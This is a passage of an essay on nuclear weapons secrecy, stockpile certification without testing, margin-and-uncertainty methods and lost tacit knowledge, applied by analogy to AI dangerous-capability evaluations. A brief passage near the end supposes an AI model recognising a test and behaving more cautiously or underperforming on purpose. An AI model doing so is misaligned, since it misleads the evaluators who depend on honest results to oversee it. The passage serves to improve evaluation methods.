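On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), while the forecast is usually given as about 6 megatons. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) links the miscalculation to the largest radioactive contamination accident in US history.

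The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers are said to have treated lithium-7 as inert, although fast neutrons can also break it up and release tritium. If that were the cause, wider review might arguably have prevented the error. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) reports that physicists already knew enough about the lithium-7 nucleus in 1954 to expect it to produce tritium. By July of that year, a Los Alamos scientist had estimated the rate to within about 8% of the modern value, mostly from existing measurements. A nuclear physicist who had asked about lithium-7 before the test could perhaps have made the same estimate.

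But Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, call the lithium explanation false. Although the 1950s calculations treated lithium-7 very crudely, the laboratory found with its modern computer codes that reactions in lithium-7 had added little to Bravo's yield. Because this contradicted a decades-old story, Bates and Chadwick asked the Lawrence Livermore laboratory to check the finding with its own codes, which gave similar results.

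The real cause is unknown. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the calculations, perhaps in the equations that describe how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat. Weapons scientists were working quickly in the mid-1950s and left few documents on how they resolved the discrepancy, so the cause may never be known.

Without knowing the cause, nobody can say that more reviewers would have found it. If the error concerned how materials behave under conditions that only a hydrogen bomb produces, an outside physicist would have had no better data than the designers. Reviewers might still have asked how far the forecast could be wrong and pressed for a larger safety margin. That would have been useful even if they hadn't found the error, but there is no evidence that secrecy prevented such questions.

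Bravo is more informative about how a secret field preserves knowledge, including errors. The lithium story appeared in internal Los Alamos documents as well as in popular histories, so people with clearances believed it too. It lasted about 70 years, until scientists with access to the design recalculated the test and a second laboratory checked their work. Outsiders could not have made that correction, and they still cannot fully check it. Bates and Chadwick published their conclusion in an open journal, but the detailed calculation is in a separate Los Alamos report numbered as a controlled publication.

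### A stockpile too secret to count

Secrecy also got in the way of planning. For more than a year after the war, even President Truman received no formal briefing on how many atomic bombs the country had. When David Lilienthal, chairman of the new Atomic Energy Commission, briefed him in April 1947, the written report left the number blank and Lilienthal told him aloud. The stockpile was far smaller than most people supposed. Figures since declassified put it at around a dozen that year.

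There was a good reason to hide the size of the stockpile from the Soviet Union, which might have been bolder had it known how few bombs there were. That reason did not apply to officials deciding how to use the bombs or how many more to build. A planner who assumes a large stockpile can write a war plan that needs more bombs than exist, and colleagues who don't know the number either will not notice. Congress also had trouble getting military information. An essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books describes a top-secret session, held after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, in which congressmen resolved to press the Secretary of Defense for it.

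### What the compartments protected

Groves had reason to fear spies. The Allies wanted to use the bomb without warning, and they worried that Germany would speed up its own programme if it learned of theirs. In early 1944 the project's leaders reported that they had discovered no espionage by Germany or its allies, only "suspicious indications". This is weak evidence that Groves's policy of compartmentalization worked, because Germany may not have tried very hard to spy on the project.

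According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Soviet agents obtained information from employees of the laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago, and US investigators broke up several of these channels during the war. Compartmentalization presumably limited the damage, since a source at Berkeley could not reveal a bomb design he had never seen.

Counterintelligence agents did not discover the Soviet spying at Los Alamos until after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission, gave the Soviet Union detailed information on the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist there, supplied material that confirmed and supplemented it. Neither knew about the other. The most damaging leaks came from the laboratory where Oppenheimer had won free discussion, which is the best argument for Groves's compartmentalization. The argument is not conclusive, because Fuchs and Hall worked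 on the bomb and would have learned a good deal about its design even under stricter rules. Such rules might have reduced what each could pass on, but might also have delayed the bomb.

Secrecy also did not cut weapons scientists off from one another completely. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes how scientists and managers in the US national laboratories adapted to the Cold War by building a "classified community" with its own secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees. This community reproduced much of ordinary scientific life for people with clearances, and it later included formal reviews between laboratories.

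By 1946, Los Alamos had ways to compare results, retain old knowledge and teach newcomers while keeping its work secret. Truslow and Smith relate that many senior scientists left after the war and that the laboratory hired a number of them back as consultants. In August 1946, 57 consultants met staff from all the Manhattan Project's laboratories to go over the technical programme. Los Alamos also ran lectures for its junior employees. About 700 people attended, and about 130 of them earned college credit.

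It is harder to tell how well this community caught its own mistakes. A later editorial, also called *Secret Science*, points out that few historians have security clearances and that those who do cannot freely discuss what they read. The known cases are those that somebody declassified or chose to talk about.

### How long do technical secrets last?

In late 1969 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, set up a task force on secrecy. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired it, and most of its members were defence insiders, including Edward Teller, a leading developer of the hydrogen bomb. The task force concluded that the classification system needed "major surgery" (Defense Science Board, 1970).

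The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average. For vital information, it advised the department not to count on more than one year. A rival can steal a secret or discover it independently, and the members believed a capable group can usually work out a technical result once it decides the effort is worthwhile. They noted that the Soviet Union had learned about the wartime bomb work very quickly. They also thought secrecy often hinders friends more than enemies, because friends obey the rules.

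These figures were the judgement of experienced people, and the report contains no systematic count of how long secrets had lasted. One of its examples fits the figures poorly. It says that neither Britain nor China was "long delayed" in developing hydrogen bombs, but Britain succeeded about five years after the first American test in 1952, and China took almost fifteen. The example shows that secrecy did not stop a determined country, but not that the secret was worthless after a year.

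The task force also argued that classification can hold back research within the United States by stifling "critical discussion and review" and keeping useful results from other American scientists. It pointed out that US work on microwave electronics and computers had pulled further ahead after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and that reactor research had sped up after declassification in the mid-1950s. Commercial demand surely contributed, so these cases do not isolate the effect of openness, but they make it hard to argue that the country lost its lead by releasing the research.

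The members therefore wanted to cut the amount of classified technical information by perhaps 90%. Basic research and most early development would be open. Secrecy would mainly cover detailed designs and special manufacturing techniques, which are harder to rediscover and more directly useful to a rival. Each document's classification would expire, generally after one to five years, unless officials had clear evidence for extending it. With fewer secrets, officials could guard the remaining ones properly. Some members thought complete openness would serve the country even better, but the group agreed that this was impractical.

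The report made an exception for serious weaknesses in weapons already in use, which it said should stay secret, particularly until they were fixed. It added that the restrictions must not keep people from recognising or fixing the problem, a condition the Army had not met at Oak Ridge.

The task force also worried that laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it harder to recruit the best scientists. One member predicted that within a decade US weapons research would be little better than mediocre. The report attributed part of the decline to isolation and to "limited accountability to one's scientific peers".

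## How are nuclear warheads certified without nuclear tests?

Weapons scientists working under these restrictions could still discover their mistakes by exploding a bomb. Bravo's designers learned from the explosion that their forecast of its yield was far too low. The United States gave up this check in 1992, carrying out its last underground test that September before a moratorium. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2006) noted that the country had not deployed a new warhead design since 1989. Without explosive tests, the laboratories have had to judge ageing warheads indirectly. AI evaluators have a related problem, because they cannot stage a disaster and must judge from test scores whether a model could help cause one.

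### What a test settled

The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* describes how a hydrogen bomb works. Conventional explosives compress the pit, a sphere or shell of plutonium, until it can sustain a chain reaction. Energy from this first stage, called the primary, then compresses a fusion stage, called the secondary. The secondary supplies most of the energy in large bombs, but it fails completely if the primary produces too little energy.

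A nuclear test showed whether the whole sequence worked in one device, but revealed much less about why. Instruments at underground tests mostly recorded overall quantities, such as the energy released by each stage, according to *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), a report written for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. The United States had carried out about 1,000 underground tests, but often only a few of them covered a particular function of a particular weapon. The laboratories also rarely tested a device close to the point where it would fail, so the test records show that warheads work but not how close they came to failing.

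The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes test results as "a crude form of validation". Scientists still had to work out why a test succeeded or failed, and they could not learn from it how the same warhead would perform after 30 years in storage. But a test could prove a confident designer wrong in front of colleagues more decisively than anything that has replaced it.

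### The stewardship cycle

In 1993 Congress and the president told the Energy Department to preserve the country's nuclear weapons expertise without nuclear tests. This led to the stockpile stewardship programme, which uses inspections, experiments and simulations to inform a formal judgement about the warheads every year.

The cycle starts with surveillance, in which technicians take warheads from the stockpile, X-ray some and dismantle others. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), surveillance began in 1958, mainly to find production defects. Planners set the sample size so that, if a defect occurred, technicians would very probably examine a faulty warhead within two years. Ageing is harder to detect this way because it may change every warhead slightly before it makes any of them fail. The council was "gravely concerned" that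 for several years surveillance had not supplied the data design teams would need to assess ageing. Funding had fallen from $195 million in 2007 to $158 million in 2009, though the government then promised to raise it.

When inspectors find something wrong, the laboratories open a significant finding investigation to determine which of four kinds of change is involved. If a part has aged, a new one can restore the original performance, provided that factory staff still know how to make it. If a factory made a mistake, investigators estimate how many warheads it affected. Sometimes the warhead matches its design, but better calculations show that it performs differently from what its designers expected. The laboratories may then revise its rated performance, replace some parts more often or withdraw it. The fourth kind of change is deliberate, usually part of a programme to extend a warhead's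 life, and the new version may differ from the one that scientists tested.

Experiments help the laboratories judge how much a change matters. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most non-nuclear parts, can still test many of them directly, and they fly otherwise complete warheads with a dummy in place of the nuclear explosive. For the nuclear parts, the laboratories use other experiments in place of nuclear tests. At Los Alamos, two large X-ray machines photograph a mock-up from two directions as explosives crush it. The mock-up contains a substitute for weapons plutonium. At Livermore, 192 laser beams heat and compress small targets to imitate some conditions inside a nuclear explosion. In subcritical experiments, scientists in Nevada use real plutonium but keep it from reaching a self-sustaining chain reaction.

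Each of these experiments covers only part of an explosion, and scientists combine the parts in computer simulations. Early simulations were usually two-dimensional, but the programme needed three dimensions because a crack or a patch of corrosion is rarely in the exact centre of a component. Between the mid-1990s and 2012, the computing power available to designers grew by a factor of about 100,000.

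A detailed simulation can still be wrong, so the laboratories check it against the archive of past tests. The National Academies define baselining as building a model of a weapon that can reproduce its nuclear and non-nuclear test history to the accuracy needed. In 2001, for example, Livermore had to build a new baseline for the W80, a cruise missile warhead designed at Los Alamos, before refurbishing it. A team with a baseline can change one thing in the model, such as the age of the plutonium, and calculate the effect.

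Reproducing old test results is limited evidence that a model is accurate, because modellers know the results beforehand and adjust some settings to fit them. The evidence is stronger when the same settings reproduce many different tests, and stronger still when the model correctly predicts a new experiment that nobody used to adjust it.

The cycle ends with the annual assessment, which President Clinton established in 1995. The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each write to the Secretary of Energy about whether the warheads are safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing. Teams from other laboratories challenge the evidence first. In the 2009 letters, all three reported that they did not need a nuclear test but warned about late surveillance data and postponed repairs. The annual letter therefore gives the people most familiar with the gaps a regular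 occasion to report them. AI evaluators usually assess a model around its release, and few have a comparable duty to reassess it a year later.

### Margin and uncertainty

Since 2001 the laboratories have organised much of this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. It applies to gates, the points in an explosion where one step must be strong enough to set off the next. Eardley and colleagues compare a gate to a spark in a petrol engine. Any spark that is strong enough ignites the fuel and releases about the same energy, but one that is slightly too weak does not ignite it at all. Designers call this sudden drop a cliff, and they want to know how far from the edge a warhead operates.

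The margin, M, is the difference between the expected performance and the minimum that works. The uncertainty, U, is how far off the estimates of those two values could be. Confidence depends on the ratio M/U, which should be well above 1.

The National Academies illustrate this with a detonator that needs 100 volts, give or take 5. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the total uncertainty is 15, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3.3. Engineers can measure these numbers by firing many detonators, but for the nuclear stages they have to estimate them.

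Suppose a primary is expected to release 10 units of energy and the secondary needs at least 7, which leaves a margin of 3. If the laboratory estimates the uncertainty at 1.5, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2, and the primary would still release enough energy if it fell short by the full 1.5. But if the uncertainty is really 3, the ratio is 1, and the same worst case would leave exactly the 7 units needed. The warhead and its expected energy are the same in both cases. An error in estimating the uncertainty is therefore as serious as a defect in the warhead, and much harder to detect.

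A ratio also means little until U is defined. If errors follow a bell curve, scientists normally express uncertainty in standard deviations, which measure how widely the values spread. The table below shows the chance that performance falls below the minimum under two common definitions of U.

| M/U | U is one standard deviation | U is two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 6 | About 1 in 44 |
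| 2 | About 1 in 44 | About 1 in 32,000 |

Definitions of M also differ. Eardley and colleagues subtract the uncertainty before they calculate the margin, which in the invented case gives the same warhead a margin of 1.5 instead of 3 and a ratio of 1 instead of 2. They note that their definition is only a convention, but someone who saw the two ratios without the definitions would conclude that one warhead was much safer than the other.

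Real errors may not follow a bell curve either. Their distribution may have long tails, meaning that extreme errors are more common than a bell curve would suggest. Eardley and colleagues explain that, in everyday terms, a long tail is the chance that something is broken. If the tails are long enough, even a ratio of 2 or 3 would not be reassuring.

### What the reviewers found weak

Congress asked for an independent review of QMU when the government wanted to use it to certify a new warhead without testing. The National Research Council published its review in 2009 and judged the method "sound and valuable" because it made the laboratories consider uncertainty systematically and direct work to the weakest points. Most of the review's criticism concerned U, the uncertainty term.

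The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* explains that the laboratories had mainly estimated uncertainty by varying the inputs to a simulation and observing how much the output changed. This shows how sensitive the simulation is to its inputs, but the simulation itself may be wrong, and varying the inputs cannot reveal an effect that the code leaves out. Some physical processes were missing from the codes, others were included only in crude form, and there might also have been important processes that nobody had recognised.

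The laboratories also used four adjustable settings, or "knobs", for processes they did not understand in detail, and set them so that the simulations matched past tests. The committee called the knobs the largest gap in scientific understanding of how a nuclear weapon explodes. A classified annex explains what the knobs represent, so outside physicists who learn of the gap cannot help to close it.

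Another weakness was that the laboratories did not measure numerical errors separately from errors in the physics. When a simulation disagreed with an experiment, scientists could therefore spend years improving a part of the model that was already correct. Two errors can also cancel out, so a faulty model matches the old tests but fails once conditions change.

The committee found no settled way to combine many uncertainties into a total, and the list of gates was incomplete. The laboratories had not agreed on whether U meant one standard deviation or two. As the table shows, that choice could change the implied chance of failure from 1 in 44 to 1 in 32,000. Access alone had not made the laboratories' results comparable, even though they shared a mission, held the same clearances and could read each other's reports.

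The committee also distinguished between two situations that can produce the same figure of 90%. In one, scientists know that about 10% of the warheads will fail because of small differences in manufacture. Assigning two warheads to a target raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. In the other, the warheads are nearly identical, and scientists are 90% confident that all of them will work. Assigning a second warhead then leaves the chance at 90%, because if one fails, they all do.

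Someone has to judge whether a new problem resembles the ones that scientists have already tested. The committee saw no way to do this without relying heavily on experienced designers, so the reliability of the designers' judgement is also part of the uncertainty. Eardley and colleagues suggested measuring it from the historical record. After informal talks with laboratory staff, they estimated that about 24 of the nearly 1,200 US nuclear tests, or about 2%, had surprised the experts, either by missing the expected yield or by producing a yield when they expected none.

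This is a rough guess, and Eardley and colleagues wanted an independent historian to do a proper count and publish it. Some tests deliberately explored uncertain designs, which would inflate the figure, but experts may have become overconfident since testing ended. Even so, a count would be very useful to outsiders because it would show how often a secret organisation's experts had been wrong without revealing how any weapon works.

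### How long plutonium lasts

The clearest example of the method is the study of how plutonium ages. The plutonium in a pit decays slowly, and each decay disturbs the surrounding metal and leaves behind a helium atom. Over decades, the damage could change how the pit behaves when explosives crush it. If pits lasted only about 45 years, the country would soon need a large factory to replace them.

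In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated the lifetimes of the main types of pit, and JASON reviewed their work. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the unclassified version of that review, concluded that the plutonium in most types of primary would last at least 100 years. For the other types, the laboratories had proposed remedies or started to introduce them.

The conclusion rested on three kinds of evidence. First, the laboratories re-examined past nuclear tests that used pits of different ages, and found no sign that ageing would harm performance within a century. Second, they studied the metal itself, including samples with added plutonium-238, which decays much faster than the usual kind, so that the samples accumulated decades of damage in a few years. The metal was resilient, partly because its atoms tend to move back into place, and it showed no sign of the internal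 swelling that radiation causes in some reactor materials. Third, scientists put the measured changes into simulations of the primary to find out how much those changes mattered.

The review defined a pit's lifetime as the time it takes for M to fall to the level of U. In the invented case above, M is 3 and U is 1.5. If ageing reduces M by 0.01 a year, the pit lasts 150 years. If U is really 2.5, it lasts 50 years. Hemley and colleagues noted that for warheads with small margins, the estimated lifetime depends heavily on how scientists handle errors. The long lifetimes therefore depended both on the plutonium and on estimates of U, the part of the method that the National Research Council would soon criticise.

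Tests showed that old plutonium had become somewhat stronger, but scientists had stretched or compressed the samples slowly at ordinary temperatures. An implosion is far faster and more violent. Hemley and colleagues did not know how relevant the results were to an implosion and asked for more work on this.

The laboratories did some research on plutonium ageing, but JASON wrote in a November 2019 letter that this work had not been "sufficiently prioritized" over the previous decade. Experiments had by then found changes in old plutonium. JASON saw no immediate problem for the stockpile, but it warned that the simulations might no longer be valid for pits that old. It called for a focused programme of experiments and urged the government to restart pit production as quickly as possible in the meantime. NNSA (2020), the agency responsible for US warheads, forwarded the letter to Congress.

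The government began a ten-year research plan in 2021. Halfway through it, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reported that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes did not cast doubt on present performance. The central finding of 2006 still holds after 20 years of further work, though scientists now measure gradual changes that they did not see then. JASON also called some statistical analyses of historical data "difficult, and risky", because the original tests were not designed to answer questions about ageing. It wanted rigorous external review of those analyses before anyone based major decisions on them.

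In July 2026 officials supplied a copy of the two-page unclassified summary with all of JASON's findings blacked out. They cited an exemption that protects internal government deliberations, not the one for classified information. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA released the text on 7 August but withheld the full report. Liang points out that slow ageing may weaken the agency's case for making pits on a large scale, including in a factory provisionally priced at $25 billion. The summary partly supports the agency's plans, since it also favours building some capacity to make pits. It contains nothing that would help anyone build a weapon, and the agency that first withheld the findings had a stake in them.

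### Confidence without explosions

A former Los Alamos deputy director, quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, said that for 50 years the weapons programme relied on nuclear testing and large-scale production to guarantee its warheads. When testing stopped, the warheads were the same, but the scientists could no longer support their assurances in the usual way. *Repairing Credibility* (2012), by the sociologists Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke, treats what followed as repair work, in which the laboratories had to restore trust in their knowledge as well as maintain the weapons.

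The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson has interviewed senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos over many years. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, he reports their view that the stockpile's reliability ultimately rests on the judgement of weapons scientists. Stewardship gives those scientists a way to build and test that judgement, as nuclear tests once did. On this account, a laser experiment is valuable partly because a young designer has to predict the result and may be wrong.

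This helps explain why some people inside the laboratories disliked QMU. Eardley and colleagues heard from scientists who feared it would displace expert judgement, and from senior designers who thought younger colleagues were neglecting the old test data in favour of simulations. Some younger designers worried about having to give precise answers to badly framed questions. Eardley and colleagues themselves insisted that the confidence a president needs is not a number like M/U. But outsiders cannot inspect judgement, and a ratio with a stated definition at least lets them ask where its numbers came from.

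Letting experts vouch for their own expertise is risky. Eardley and colleagues cited NASA, which once put the chance of a fatal space shuttle crash at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in a little over 100 flights. Laboratory managers also have a stake in the conclusion, because their budgets depend on the belief that stewardship works and needs money.

Some specialists doubt that certification without nuclear tests can work indefinitely. *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that this foundation is eroding. Ageing and repairs have made today's warheads physically different from those that were tested, and nobody can settle whether the differences matter without a nuclear test. This does not show that the differences are large. The National Research Council, which had access to classified evidence, concluded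 in 2012 that the technical means of maintaining the stockpile without tests had become better than its experts had expected ten years earlier. It made this conclusion conditional on continued funding, surveillance and skilled staff.

No nuclear test has checked these judgements, so the record cannot prove that stewardship has kept the warheads reliable. It does show that, over several decades, scientists working in secret found defects, revised their estimates and admitted to gaps. Their method would have been of little use without the large budgets, permanent institutions and repeated outside reviews that supported it.

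### A ratio for AI evaluations

The same ratio can describe a test of a dangerous AI capability, except that a model must score below a danger threshold for developers to call it safe, whereas a warhead must perform above a minimum. The margin is how far the measured score falls below the threshold. The uncertainty is how much higher the score could go with better elicitation, plus any doubt about where the threshold should be.

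In the invented case of the five evaluators, the model scored 12% against a threshold of 20%, so the margin was 8 points. If the evaluators believed that better elicitation could add at most 4 points, they would have calculated a ratio of 2 and felt fairly safe. Evaluator A then reached 40%, which showed that better elicitation could add at least 28 points and that the real ratio was below 0.3. The other four had measured the score correctly but badly underestimated U.

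They also had no means of correcting it. Testing the model another thousand times with the same prompts would only have made the 12% more precise, because repetition reduces random error but not the error from a weak method. The National Research Council found the same mistake in the weapons simulations, where scientists varied the inputs without addressing the flaws in the code. Evaluators can learn more about U by giving the model to a separate team with more time and better tools, and measuring how much the score rises. If that team adds 3 points, a margin of 8 is moderately reassuring, but if it adds 15, the first score was nearly useless as evidence of safety.

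So when evaluators keep their elicitation methods secret, others lack the evidence to estimate U, unless the evaluators at least publish how many points those methods added on each test.

The threshold can be wrong too. In the National Academies' example, engineers know that a detonator needs about 100 volts because they have fired many detonators. Nobody has established in the same way that a model becomes dangerous when it solves 20% of a set of tasks. Experts choose the figure by considering what a real attacker would need, and one careful group could reasonably choose 10% while another chooses 40%. A model that scores 12% has a margin of 8 points below the 20% threshold, which is smaller than the 30-point difference between the two groups' figures.

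The ratio may also shrink after release, even if the model's parameters stay the same, because users develop better prompts, connect it to new tools and let it work for longer. An assessment that was sound in January could be out of date by June, much as a pit's margin declines over decades. An evaluator could estimate how fast scores on older models rose after release and use that to set a date for retesting. Otherwise, people may keep citing a low score long after it stops being informative.

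### Why a model is not a warhead

Weapons scientists study a small number of fixed designs. The United States had seven main types of warhead in 2012, and the laboratories had known most of them for decades. They could commit to a ten-year research plan on plutonium because the warheads' plutonium cores, called pits, would still be in the stockpile when it ended. AI developers replace their models within months. An evaluation team that took even two years to understand one model would finish after most users had moved on to another.

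The archive also loses value more quickly in AI. The National Academies concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without testing if its design was close enough to ones already tested, and asked them to find a way to measure that closeness. A developer who tests a new model lightly because it resembles the previous one makes the same argument. But designers can compare two warheads part by part, using physics that applies to both, while two models with similar architectures can differ greatly in what they can do. Old AI evaluations are still useful for teaching and for finding common mistakes, but they are poor evidence about a new model's abilities.

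AI evaluators, by contrast, can test the model itself. They can copy it easily, run it thousands of times, change one condition at a time and keep every transcript. They can also make tasks gradually harder until the model fails, and so study its behavior near the threshold, a region that nuclear tests rarely reached. Weapons scientists turned to simulations because they could no longer carry out nuclear tests, but an AI company has no comparable reason to rely on a few runs with one set of prompts.

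AI evaluators can check whether a model gives correct advice about growing a virus, but they cannot let someone release the virus to find out whether the advice was enough. Nuclear tests had confirmed that a sufficiently strong primary sets off the secondary, so weapons scientists knew what outcome their margins had to ensure. In AI, whether a capability measured by a test score leads to real harm depends on the skill, money and persistence of people who have not yet tried to cause it.

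But copies of a model are usually identical, so if evaluators have missed a dangerous ability, every copy has it. This resembles the second of the two 90% cases, in which either all the warheads work or none do.

Unlike a warhead, an AI model may also recognise a test from its artificial setting or wording, and then act more cautiously than it would with a real user or perform below its ability. More runs would not correct this, since the model might recognise the test every time. The error would belong in U, but evaluators could not detect it by comparing test results only with one another. They would need evidence from outside the tests, such as records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use or measurements of its internal activity, and companies keep most of that evidence private.

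## What knowledge is lost when few people may hold it?

Stockpile stewardship depends on the judgement of experienced designers, who eventually retire. Their reports stay in the archive but contain only part of what they knew. Philosophers and sociologists call the rest tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people have but cannot fully write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and pass on impersonally, for instance in documents or computer files. A cycling manual contains explicit knowledge, but reading it is not enough to learn to ride.

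When people stop practising a skill, it is lost with the last person who has it unless someone learned it from them, even if documents about it survive for centuries. Secrecy increases this risk by limiting how many people may learn the skill.

### The argument for "uninvention"

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could partly forget how to make nuclear weapons (reprinted in MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). They reasoned that designing and building these weapons takes judgement, which people acquire only through practice and pass on by working together, as a master does with an apprentice. Skills also decay without use. If all work on the weapons stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the judgement might be lost even though the diagrams would survive. Anyone who started again would have to reinvent much of the weapon, which might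 be as hard as inventing it was the first time. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this loss "uninvention" and did not claim that it would be permanent.

MacKenzie and Spinardi found their first evidence in the Manhattan Project, whose physicists badly underestimated the job. Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller that designing the bomb would be easy once they had the plutonium. The first plan for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, but within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the trouble came from missing facts, such as how many stray neutrons reactor-made plutonium gives off. Much of it was practical, because workers had to learn skills such as moulding high explosive into precise shapes without cracks or bubbles. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that technological skill had proved as important as nuclear physics.

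They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. They did not seek security clearance, so they asked how designers work and left out the features of particular weapons. One designer estimated that the computer codes accounted for 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only half. A forecast within 25% of the measured yield counted as "pretty good". Designers relied on experience to decide which parts of a calculation to trust. A physicist new to the work needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee thought the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another thought it had about seventy. One interviewee had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but could not, because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

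Factory workers needed judgement too. For one cruise missile warhead, they had to spot when a metal surface turned from shiny to slightly hazy, and no instrument they tried detected the change as well as the human eye. Each month, factories also sent Livermore's designers 150 to 200 reports for each type of weapon, asking whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that the designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, since many of them opposed a test ban that threatened their work. But they reported that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have gained from saying that their codes were enough.

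### Countries that had the instructions

If written instructions were enough to build a nuclear bomb, a country that obtained them should have built one much faster than the Americans did. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared national nuclear weapons programmes.

| Programme | Help with weapon design | Start and first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942–1945 |
| Soviet Union | Detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs | 1945–1949 |
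| Britain | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947–1952 |
| France | No known attempt to copy | 1955–1960 |
| China | Shredded but legible Soviet papers on implosion | About 1955–1964 |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American plutonium bomb because that seemed safer than using its own design. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later recalled that they had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

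Britain also tried to copy the bomb, using a manual that its Los Alamos veterans had compiled from memory. They could list the components clearly, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium. The explosive charges shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with PVC tape. In 1944 planners had expected the whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, but by early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The British also changed the core, partly for safety, so they never made the copy they had intended.

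This comparison cannot isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. Every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, usually a much larger job than designing the weapon, and some had less money than the United States or were in less of a hurry. Every foreign programme's first test also seems to have succeeded. So the record suggests that instructions save less time than one would expect, but that a determined state can rebuild the missing skill within a decade.

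### Published physics, computers and new experiments

One objection to the argument is that published physics is now good enough. The Livermore laboratory tested this in the 1960s by asking three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes this "Nth Country Experiment". The physicists produced a design, but they did not have to cast the explosives or machine the plutonium, the steps on which the Soviet and British teams had lost much of their time.

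Iraq is a better test because it tried to build the weapon with modern equipment. It had computers, weapons-related programs, a thorough collection of published research, and furnaces and high-speed cameras from Western companies. Its programme began in the mid-1970s but had not produced a bomb by 1991. Inspectors found at least five designs, each better than the last but all primitive. The core was so close to a chain reaction that one inspector thought a fall from a desk could be dangerous. MacKenzie and Spinardi blamed a shortage of skilled people. But Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which left Iraq to enrich uranium by harder methods, so lack of skill explains only part of the failure.

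An earlier pause in nuclear testing shows what can happen when designers rely on computers instead of experience. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years from 1958. Designers came to trust their calculations more, and according to one interviewee, young staff "really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how the decay of tritium, which boosts the first stage of a bomb, would affect older weapons. After 1992, the laboratories could no longer use such tests to correct their calculations.

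Stockpile stewardship has since given designers new experiments and better simulations, which they check against the test archive. The National Research Council's favourable verdict in 2012 is evidence against any rapid decline. However, designers can learn only about parts of an explosion from these experiments and simulations, and nobody can now practise on a complete one.

MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves conceded that everyone now knows a bomb is possible, which saves a new programme from doubt and from many dead ends. They also acknowledged that the nuclear power industry and makers of armour-piercing charges keep some of the relevant skills in use, and that a crude bomb might need much less judgement than a compact modern warhead. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons programme, alongside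 changes to its materials, institutions and public meaning. This is more defensible than expecting the loss of knowledge to bring about disarmament by itself.

No nuclear state has stopped work for two generations, so the full prediction remains untested. However, a single manufacturing skill was lost in less than twenty years.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some US warheads, including the W76, which the Navy carries on submarines. The government will not reveal what the material is or does. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled almost all the equipment. In 2000 NNSA began a programme to extend the W76's life and found that it needed more Fogbank.

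By then NNSA no longer knew how to make Fogbank, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the expert staff had retired or left. NNSA recognised this as one of the programme's highest risks and made a sensible plan to build a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise meanwhile in a small surviving pilot plant, and look into a substitute material.

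NNSA carried out no part of the plan as intended. The new factory, due to start in March 2005, opened about a year late after disputes over safety rules. NNSA moved money away from the pilot plant, so staff there did less work than planned. It also dropped the substitute for Fogbank, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In a report on lessons from another warhead, NNSA wrote that this kind of assumption is often wrong. The Navy also preferred Fogbank, because warheads containing it had worked in nuclear tests.

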